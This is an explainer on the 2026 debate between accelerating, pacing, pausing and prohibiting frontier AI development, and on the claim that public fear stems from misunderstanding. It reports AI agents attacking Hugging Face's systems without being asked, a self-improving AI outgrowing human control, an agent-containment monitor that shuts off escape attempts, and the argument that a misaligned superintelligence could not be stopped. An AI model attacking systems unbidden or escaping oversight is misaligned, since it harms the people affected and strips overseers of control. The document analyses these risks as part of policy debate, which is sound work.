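# Arguments for Speeding Up AI Development and for Slowing It Down, and the Claim That Fear of AI Comes from Misunderstanding

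## What the dispute over AI's pace is about

The dispute over AI's pace is about how fast companies should build more capable artificial intelligence, and whether anyone should deliberately hold them back. Some industry leaders want development to continue at full speed alongside safety work. Others, now including the heads of several leading AI companies, want it to go more slowly, and some campaigners want a halt or a ban. A recurring claim in the dispute, referred to here as the misunderstanding claim, is that people resist AI mainly because they do not understand it or because somebody has misled them about it.

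In August 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Syzov (2026) in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*. Public debate often confuses the question of why people feel this way with the question of whether their feelings should affect how fast companies build AI.

### What a slowdown would slow

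Nearly all of the argument is about developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer first trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. This takes weeks or months of computing power ("compute") from thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further, rewarding useful answers and completed tasks, until it can follow instructions and work as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser.

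Developers don't specify a finished model's abilities in advance. Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that new abilities can appear unintentionally and unpredictably as developers scale models up. Developers therefore test what the model could help someone do, such as mount a cyberattack, and how well it is aligned, meaning how reliably it pursues what its developers and users intend. Finally, they release it to everyone or to selected customers, usually with filters and monitoring. In practice the stages overlap, and a company may use a model internally for some time before selling it.

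Building a model and selling it are separate steps, so slowing development differs from restricting use. In 2026 the US government restricted use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not cap the training of the next ones.

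Limits on use may be enough if the main danger is a customer with bad intentions. They do much less about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. This happens inside the company, before any release. Some people worry that it could quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, while nobody knows how to align such a system. At worst, they fear, humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future, a danger known as existential risk.

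### Positions from full speed to a ban

Acceleration is the position that AI development should go as fast as possible, or at least that nobody should deliberately slow it. Its best-known advocate in 2026 is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He wanted AI built "as fast as we can" in a September interview report from CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Huang also sees no need for new laws or regulations, because "the market forces are already there" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

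Even so, Huang added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Only weeks before the CBS interview, he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) noted in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. His condition about unsafe products concerns release, whereas the people who want a slowdown are mostly worried about training.

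Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks that companies should move at whatever speed is safe and that each should judge that speed for itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Huang than to the advocates of a slowdown. He accepts that a single company might pause over safety concerns, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), but he rejects a slowdown that companies agree on together. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, and "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", he said in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also argued there that companies should spend most of their compute on serving people rather than on racing towards recursive self-improvement.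 If every lab did that voluntarily, the advocates of a slowdown would get much of what they want without an agreement.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out the idea most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The outsiders would be embedded evaluators, who are experts from independent organisations with employee-like access to an AI company to check its safety practices. Huamani describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei's next steps are common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt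 to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has taken the same position, saying that progress will stay rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's essay. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to leaving it to a few companies.

Zuckerberg and Amodei agree that a developer should slow down when safety requires it, but they disagree about whether it can do so alone. Zuckerberg thinks each lab has both the incentive and the ability, partly because it faces legal liability for harm. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by employees, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the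 same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing no matter what the others do, though all would do better if all held back. The Muse delay is only weak evidence against this, because Meta postponed one product, and a lab that postpones training its next frontier model probably gives up a good deal more.

A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing AI models above some level of capability. It can last for a fixed period or depend on test results. Alaga and Schuett propose the second kind. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and development, other developers learn of the discovery and stop related work, and all of them resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Amodei rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" to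 stop or pause AI development. He cites the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In practice, pausing and pacing overlap, since a company that waits for evaluators to approve its next training run has paused that run.

Prohibition is a ban on building some kind of AI, usually superintelligence, until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. The statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. A prohibition has no end date, unlike a fixed pause, so developers bear the burden of showing that it should end.

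These positions do not quite fit on a single scale from fast to slow. Someone could want AI for medicine and weather forecasting to advance as quickly as possible and also want a ban on superintelligence. They would oppose a broad pause but support the ban, which looks like the more drastic measure.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
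- October 2025: the institute publishes its statement for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 28 July 2026: 1,134 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI, as Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes his three-step plan, and Anthropic promises outside evaluators permanent access, a commitment covered by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.
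- Mid-September 2026: Altman, Musk and Hassabis support the plan, while Zuckerberg and Huang oppose a coordinated slowdown.
- November 2026: Amodei proposes principles for US legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

In 2023 most calls for a pause came from outside the leading labs. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind in 2026, citing faster progress and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. By December 2026 the industry's leaders were on opposite sides of the dispute.

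The split exists even within companies. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July letter, and seven weeks later Zuckerberg distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown. The two acts are just about compatible, because the signers asked for the means to slow down later and, as Stan stresses, not for an immediate slowdown. More than 1,300 people had signed by August, according to Fist and Khan, two policy researchers who wrote about the letter that month, but their signatures don't necessarily show support for slowing down now.

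### Three separate questions

One explanation for resistance to AI is that people misunderstand it, either because they lack knowledge or because somebody has frightened them. Huang favours the second version. "Warning is good, scaring is less good", he said in March, in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). By July he was complaining that some AI leaders frightened Americans with predictions of unemployment, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). In September he dismissed predictions of human extinction as irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

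After the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for the public backlash against AI, Amodei replied that the main cause was a lack of trust in companies, governments and the technology industry, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Глава Anthropic назвав недовіру причиною негативного ставлення до ШІ* (2026). He added that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the large benefits they had promised. Someone could resist AI for either of those reasons without having misunderstood anything.

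The dispute over how fast AI should advance is about what people gain when benefits arrive sooner, how much speed adds to the chance of disaster, and whether a slowdown in one place would simply give someone else the lead.

A narrower and more technical question is whether researchers can find and fix the faults in each generation of models before the next one arrives if development continues at full speed. Huang says of innovation and safety, "You can definitely have both at the same time." Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

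An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Imagine a country where most people oppose AI because they mistakenly believe that chatbots can read their thoughts. A decent explanation might change their minds. But the country's developers cannot tell whether their newest agents will obey an order to shut down. Slowing down could be wise there, although hardly anyone opposes AI for a good reason. Now suppose instead that people understand AI very well and dislike it because it will eliminate many of their jobs. But the developers have reliable safety tests, the government can afford to compensate the workers, and the next models would cure several common cancers. A slowdown could then be a mistake, even if the opposition is well informed.

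Whether safety work can keep up with AI development is also a separate question from how fast development should go. Slowing down may do harm even if safety work is falling behind, when the only effect is to put a more reckless developer in the lead. And a society might want more time to deal with unemployment even if safety work is keeping up.

Public understanding bears on the right pace in one way. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and anyone who agrees will probably give more weight to informed objections than to mistaken ones. So the misunderstanding claim, if true, would weaken the appeal to public opinion as a reason for slowing down, but it wouldn't affect the technical reasons. The claim also fits poorly with the people who signed the July letter. They build AI, so unfamiliarity with it can hardly explain their worries, though they might be wrong for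 some other reason.

Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different questions:

| Evidence | Question it bears on | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Why people resist AI | A link between knowledge and attitude does not show which causes which |
| Experiments that give people information | Why people resist AI | A change of mind after reading a short text may not last |
| Surveys of experts | Why people resist AI; how fast it should advance | Experts may have a stake in the answer, and they disagree |
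| Economic models | How fast AI should advance | Results depend on assumed probabilities of disaster |
| Studies of competition between companies and countries | How fast AI should advance | Rivals' reactions to a slowdown are hard to predict |
| The record of AI in use | Whether safety can keep up; how fast AI should advance | Stronger systems may fail in new ways |
| Case histories of other technologies and of earlier AI pauses | How fast AI should advance; whether safety can keep up | AI may differ from the earlier cases in ways that matter |

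## The case made by those who want AI to move fast

Supporters of faster AI development disagree on some points. They have made their case mostly in interviews, conference talks and a few long essays, and many of their arguments date from 2023.

### Andreessen's essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, a few months after an open letter asked for a six-month pause. He predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He thought public alarm was a moral panic of the kind that greets most new technologies. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will.

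Andreessen also argued that some AI executives encouraged alarm about AI because they would profit from rules that kept competitors out. He compared them to the bootleggers who supported America's ban on alcohol because they sold illegal liquor, while Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong. He wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, and he thought the greatest danger was that China would dominate the technology.

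In October 2023 Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by blocking AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

Marc Andreessen's argument that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster has aged badly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so without being asked, and they didn't need to be alive to do it. Andreessen's other arguments have held up better, and by 2026 Huang, Zuckerberg and Trump were all using versions of them.

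### The argument in outline

Put together from their speeches and essays, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. More capable AI will bring large benefits, and people lose something whenever those benefits arrive late.
2. Developers learn to make AI safe mainly by building it and seeing how it behaves in use.
3. Customers and courts already punish companies that sell unsafe products.
4. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take the lead.
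5. Restricting AI leaves it in the hands of a few people, which is more dangerous than spreading it widely.
6. Frightening people about AI does harm of its own.

Supporters of speed conclude that nobody should deliberately slow AI development, and that safety work should continue alongside it. Someone could think the rivalry with China is exaggerated and still favour speed. But the case is hard to make without the claims that learning from use and markets help make AI safe. If neither does, the benefits of AI show only that a slowdown would sacrifice a lot, and it might still be justified.

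### Benefits forgone

Zuckerberg gives the fullest list of benefits in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. He expects people to have superintelligence within a few years. He says everyone will have an agent working day and night on their health, career and finances, a tutor in every subject, and the means to start a business without raising money or hiring a large team. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, began funding biology to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now thinks this will be possible much sooner.

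Huang talks more about countries than about individuals. At a G20 meeting in September, he compared AI to water, roads and electricity and said "the single worst outcome" for a country was to be left behind, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms*.

Delay does cause harm, since a patient who dies in the year before a cure arrives gains nothing from it. Estimating that harm and comparing it with the risk of disaster requires economic models. But Huang's remark is about adopting AI, while most proposals for a slowdown are about building the next frontier models. A country could put today's models into every hospital and school while its developers took longer over the next generation. The benefits count against slowing development only if they depend on capabilities that don't exist yet, and if the lack of those capabilities is what is delaying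 them. Zuckerberg himself points to another source of delay when he asks regulators to streamline how they test and approve new treatments.

Zuckerberg also counts AI's effect on jobs as a benefit, though many people would count it as a harm. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so if AI can invent immensely valuable new things, it will make more sense to use that power for invention than for automating existing jobs. The trade publication PPC Land observes that he treats automation and invention as competing uses of a fixed pool. But whoever owns the computing power will use it where it earns the most, and replacing expensive workers may be very profitable. Zuckerberg partly concedes this, since he expects a much harder transition if labs that focus on automating office work take the lead.

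### Safety learned through use

At the G20 meeting, Huang asked governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He compared AI to cars, which became safer as they advanced (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*). On this view, engineers need to keep building AI to learn what goes wrong.

The best recent example for Huang's argument may be Nvidia's own platform for containing AI agents, which the company released after the attack on Hugging Face. One part keeps an agent in an isolated environment with restricted access to files, tools and networks. Another runs on separate Nvidia hardware, monitors the agent and can shut it off within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia executive said the platform could have stopped the attack if frontier labs had been using it when they tested their models.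 That claim is easy to make in hindsight, but the platform's release fits the sequence of failure, diagnosis and repair that Huang describes.

Zuckerberg similarly argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws. He extends the point to alignment, arguing that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so developers will have had to solve alignment with individuals' interests by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents.

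This last inference is hasty. People have adopted many products that didn't serve their interests, such as cigarettes. Millions of ordinary conversations are also weak evidence of how a model would behave in a situation no customer has put it in, such as directing the research that produces its successor.

Learning from use works when early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. Cars meet both conditions, since one crash doesn't cause a million others and crashes are easy to notice. People who want a slowdown doubt that the most capable AI will meet either condition. Zuckerberg's treatment of biological weapons shows the difficulty. He admits that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and he proposes to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That plan is sensible if the first example is a failed attempt to make a weapon, but much less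 so if it is a pandemic.

### Market incentives and liability

Huang says companies should answer for their products under existing law before legislators write new rules for AI. In his CBS interview, he accused the labs that ask for regulation of "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Trump also thinks existing criminal and civil law can deal with AI.

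In other industries, customers stop buying a product that hurts them, and courts make the seller pay for the damage, so the seller has good reason to prevent it. These incentives are weaker when the victims aren't customers, since they can't stop buying the product. They hardly work at all when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A firm worth a trillion dollars has no more to lose from a ten-trillion-dollar disaster than from one that bankrupts it, and after a large enough disaster there might be nobody left to sue. Liability therefore suits ordinary accidents much better than existential risk. Judging whether it has worked even for ordinary accidents requires looking at the record of AI in use.

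Huang's accusation may have some force against proposals for companies to slow down together. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, so the companies might need an exemption. But a lab can let outside evaluators into its offices without an exemption from any law.

### Rivalry with China

Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history. He says rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", and any policy that delays American releases by a month could threaten it. Trump puts the point more simply: "Whoever wins AI, WINS". On 14 September he also suggested that the push to slow down might be a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

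Supporters of speed disagree about export controls on advanced chips. Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep them because they slow China's labs. Huang has campaigned against them. He complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and warned that what harms China can often harm America too (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). If a month's lead matters as much as Zuckerberg says, selling China the chips it needs to catch up looks like a serious mistake. Huang could reasonably answer that America's strength lies in getting the world to use its technology, but that position gives him less reason to treat a short delay at home as a disaster.

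Despite his warning about a single month, Zuckerberg allows that American labs may sometimes extend their lead, and that in those cases "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions." This is close to what advocates of pacing want. Predicting how China would respond to a slowdown requires evidence about competition between companies and countries.

### The danger of concentrating power

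Zuckerberg's most distinctive argument is that the safe course is to give everyone a superintelligent agent and let people check one another. People's values conflict, he says, so no single superintelligence could serve everyone, and whoever controlled the only one would dominate everybody else. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He says the same applies to cybersecurity and business.

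The example works because a lawsuit is an even contest with a judge in charge. But with an engineered virus, the attacker has to succeed only once, while the defenders have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine as the virus spreads. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, because he says defenders must always have more power and resources than attackers, and sometimes better models. In that case, safety depends on keeping the right people ahead, and giving everyone the same agent would not do that.

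He also sees a problem with recursive self-improvement. An AI system that improved its own efficiency, he writes, might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power and so outweigh everyone else combined. Suppose the system runs on a share *s* of the world's computing power and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else. It outweighs the rest when *s* × *k* is greater than 1 − *s*, or equivalently when *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, as in his example, the system needs just under 1% of the world's computing power.

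Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting the great majority of it to people's own goals. That would not be enough in his own example, where a self-improving system with 10% of the world's computing power would have about eleven times as much intelligence as everyone else combined. The remedy works only if the gains in efficiency reach everyone's agents almost at once. Rivals might copy those gains within months, but that might be too slow if the system was improving quickly.

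In his August essay, he conceded that labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving AI gives any indication of harmful behaviour. Five weeks later he rejected an industry-wide slowdown and said each company should judge for itself how fast it can safely move. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no such indication has appeared yet. His disagreement with Amodei would then be partly about how to interpret the incidents of 2026.

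Zuckerberg's critics have mostly attacked the choice he offers. A reply on Jeremy Daly's website, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls it a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Governments could also require independent audits, regulate the riskiest uses or make companies pay for the harm they cause. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* accepts that concentrated AI is a real danger but objects that "access is not power". Someone who uses an agent supplied by Meta does not control it the way Meta does. In a letter to Meta, Rep. Khanna's office (2026) made a related point about ownership, saying that a few companies should not control the algorithms and data.

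Meta has taken some steps to address this criticism. It is letting other people run and modify some of its models by opening their weights, the adjustable values that determine how a model behaves. Its independent directors will also have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). These measures give outsiders more than access, though Zuckerberg still controls the company.

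Even if Zuckerberg is right about concentration, it isn't obvious that slowing down causes it. If every leading lab took twice as long over its next model, there would still be as many labs as before. Rules that only large companies could afford to follow would be more worrying, and so would a policy that restricted releases but let training continue. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous course is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and some of his opponents would agree. His argument is a better reason to be careful about how a slowdown works than to reject every slowdown.

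### The harm done by fear

Huang has argued that warnings about AI are themselves dangerous. In January he complained that most public messages about AI were pessimistic, and said that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", in remarks reposted by Slashdot. In May he said that predictions of an AI apocalypse could lead to shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). Presumably he meant that young people won't train for a job they expect a machine to take. In September he told the podcast host Ezra Klein that frightened young people might not go to college.

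These effects are plausible, and researchers could measure some of them. But they count against warnings only if the warnings are false or exaggerated. A fire alarm also frightens people and interrupts their work. So the argument depends on how likely a disaster is, and Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030.

Klein cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that AI has a 10–20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang said the estimate had no basis in science: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, adds that Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess". Huang is right that nobody can calculate the probability, but zero is also an estimate, and a lack of evidence supports 0% no better than it supports 10%. The date also matters, because someone who fears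 a catastrophe in 2035 can agree with everything Huang said about 2030.

He also says that the people who predict doom have a "horrible" track record. The criticism is fair where their predictions about jobs or earlier models have proved wrong. It means less for predictions of extinction, because anyone alive to check one will find that it hasn't come true.

### Three versions of the misunderstanding claim

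The complaint about fear leads to the claim that the fear comes from misunderstanding. Supporters of that claim tend to conflate three explanations, each of which would call for a different remedy.

One explanation for fear of AI is that people know too little about it. Andreessen's charge of a category error is an example, because it implies that anyone who understood what AI is would stop being afraid. So is the common advice to understand AI rather than fear it, which Huang came close to repeating when he told Klein that everyone ought to "be evidence based, be scientific". Researchers who study science communication call this the deficit model, the view that public opposition to a technology comes from lack of knowledge and falls as knowledge rises.

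Another explanation, and Huang's usual complaint, is that insiders have misled the public. In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", said the same about predictions that it would destroy half of American jobs, and warned policymakers against "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Trump makes the most extreme version of this claim. On 14 September he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) counted six social media posts that day, in which he also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

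The word "hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, which is a stronger charge than being wrong. Huang came close to making that charge when he said of the AI leaders that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he added that he didn't know what their motives were. In July he had suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would benefit them. Trump, however, asked why AI firms wanted regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". These claims about how regulation would affect the companies that ask for it contradict each other. Neither account explains the whistleblower Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its pace of development and whom Huang praised for "great courage".

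The remaining explanation is that the industry has communicated badly. In July, according to The News International, Huang said that the warnings had done their job and that companies should now promote AI's advantages. Meta had already launched an advertising campaign that used nostalgia to sell an optimistic view of AI, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*. Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Wants Tech Execs to Stop Laying Off Workers* describes the industry's trouble as "a major PR crisis". On this account, the companies have failed to show people what AI could do for them, and the public hasn't made much of a mistake.

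Amodei's August 2026 diagnosis, that people lack trust and are still waiting for the promised benefits, competes with all three. People who doubt a company's honesty will also doubt its advertisements, so better advertising could fail to reduce their hostility. Proof that doesn't depend on the company's word might help, such as an outside inspection or a benefit people can see for themselves.

| Why people resist AI | What should reduce their resistance | What would count against the explanation |
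|---|---|---|
| They know too little about it | Teaching them how it works | Better-informed people resist just as much |
| Insiders' warnings have misled them | Fewer or milder warnings | Their objections have little to do with what the insiders warned about |
| The industry has explained itself badly | Clearer examples and better publicity | People who have seen the examples still object |
| They do not trust the people in charge | Outside checks and benefits they can see | People who trust the companies resist just as much |

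More than one explanation could be true, and how much each one explains may differ from issue to issue. Local opposition to data centres, for example, often has little to do with extinction. Meta has responded to it by setting up a fund for the communities where it builds, starting with $1 billion, and promising to keep energy prices from rising and to invest in schools. Zuckerberg writes that extra tax revenue from a Meta data centre paid for a $50,000 bonus for teachers in one Louisiana parish. Meta therefore seems to accept that these communities have real interests at stake and don't just lack information. Opinion surveys can show whether the same is true of the wider public.

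### What Huang concedes

Huang is less extreme than his 0% suggests. On 14 September, Trump telephoned him while he was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Huang agreed with much of what the president said but did not use the word "hoax" himself, and in the same appearance he said that companies should listen to whistleblowers. He also advised labs to slow down or stop for a while if they felt out of control, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. Dina's headline places this advice in August, but Huang gave it in September, only days before CBS broadcast his call to go as fast as possible.

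Huang qualified that call in the same CBS interview with the words "but not faster than we should". He went further with Klein, saying that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". Ruberry (2026) highlights this remark in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*. Huang may have meant it as a challenge to the labs to stop exaggerating, but taken literally, it is a more drastic remedy than anything in Amodei's plan.

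Huang and Amodei agree that a lab which can't control its AI shouldn't carry on as before. They disagree about whether any lab is in or close to that position, and about who should decide. Huang leaves the decision to the company's own sense of whether it is in control, but pressure from investors and rivals gives the company strong reasons to believe that it is. Amodei wants outsiders inside the labs partly because of this problem. Huang could accept them without contradicting his concessions, but he prefers companies to put their engineers to work on safety and verification.

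### Nvidia's interest in selling chips

Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train and run frontier models, and its fortunes depend on how many they buy. Its shares fell 3.4% on the first day of trading after Amodei called for a slowdown. Huang also has an interest in exports. Axios notes that his good relations with the Trump administration have coincided with several policy victories for Nvidia, including permission to resume selling some AI chips to China.

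None of this shows that his arguments are wrong. If cars became safer because people drove them, that is true whether a chipmaker or a professor says it. His interest matters most where listeners have to take his word, as with the 0% or his rivals' motives. A man in his position would probably say these things whether or not they were true, so his saying them is weak evidence either way. For the same reason, his concessions deserve more attention than his reassurances, although he risks little by promising to shut down labs under a condition he believes will never arise.

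His interest is also mixed. As Hong points out in the October article, a greater effort to protect computers from rogue agents would sell chips too. Nvidia also earns money when people use existing models, which could continue under pacing. A serious accident that turned the public against AI for a decade would badly hurt Nvidia's business, so the company has some reason to care about safety, though perhaps not enough.

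The same caution applies to everyone else in the dispute. Critics say Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety campaigns could protect the companies' market position. Meta has struggled to keep up with rivals that don't publish their models, according to Fortune (2026), and it would gain if the industry came to see open models as the safe choice. PPC Land noted in a headline that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, which is how Meta makes most of its money. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude nearly all of the leading figures.

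### Buterin's variant

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a different kind of acceleration in his November 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general but thought AI was different because it could produce minds more capable than human ones. He suggested speeding up the technologies that make defence easier than attack, and called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

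His examples include air filters and early-warning systems that would make pandemics less dangerous, software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. A world with these defenses could live with more powerful AI, because a criminal or a rogue system would find it harder to do damage. He also thought it would need less surveillance and central control, since people tend to accept a powerful protector when attack is easy, and then have to worry about what that protector might do.

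Buterin is as afraid of concentrated power as Zuckerberg, but he is less confident that competition will prevent it. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have the advantage once everyone has a superintelligent agent. Buterin thinks the market won't necessarily build defences first on its own, so people have to deliberately choose and fund them. But many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. For example, a thief could use the same AI that engineers use to find and repair software flaws.

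In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered what to do if defensive technology did not arrive in time. He favoured making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to pause. Large AI chips would need fresh authorisation every week from several international bodies, which could withhold it to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

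## The case made by those who want AI slowed or stopped

Buterin would cut the world's computing power only as a last resort. Other people want to slow AI development now, and some want to stop it. They include company heads preparing to train the next frontier models, and campaigners who regard those companies as the main danger.

### What they agree on

People who want AI slowed or stopped argue that some harms are permanent. A developer who waits too long can still build the model later, but may not get a second chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Delay also does permanent harm when patients die before a cure arrives. The argument therefore supports special caution about disasters from which humanity as a whole could not recover, but not equal caution about every fault in a chatbot.

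They also think developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone can learn to check it. If so, continuing at full speed means that each new model adds to a backlog of behaviour nobody understands.

Those who want AI slowed or stopped also think no company can safely slow down alone, but their reasons differ. Company heads fear losing ground to rivals, so they want rules that bind their competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Campaigners for a ban think one company's restraint would save nobody, because a rival's superintelligence would be just as deadly. They therefore want rules that bind the whole world.

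### The 2023 letter

In its letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify, and said governments should impose one if the labs refused. The signers wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, outside auditors to check that developers followed them, and governments to set up regulators and fund safety research. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

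No leading lab paused. Four months later Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI. The signers had named a minimum length for the pause but no measurable test for ending it, so even a lab willing to pause would have had trouble knowing when to resume.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

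### The case for prohibition

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that works on the dangers of superintelligence. He and its president, Nate Soares, made the fullest case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers produce an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals and can't read them off afterwards.
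2. Rewarding good behaviour does not reliably instil the goal that the developers had in mind. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because it led their ancestors to nourishing food, and now they satisfy it with artificial sweeteners.
3. A superintelligence would therefore want things that nobody intended, and it would have little reason to keep people alive while it pursued them.
4. People could not stop it.
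5. Developers can test their alignment methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence and put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. They suggest that monitoring start at as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, because such methods would let people do more with fewer chips. They accept that governments might have to destroy data centres by force in a country that refused to comply.

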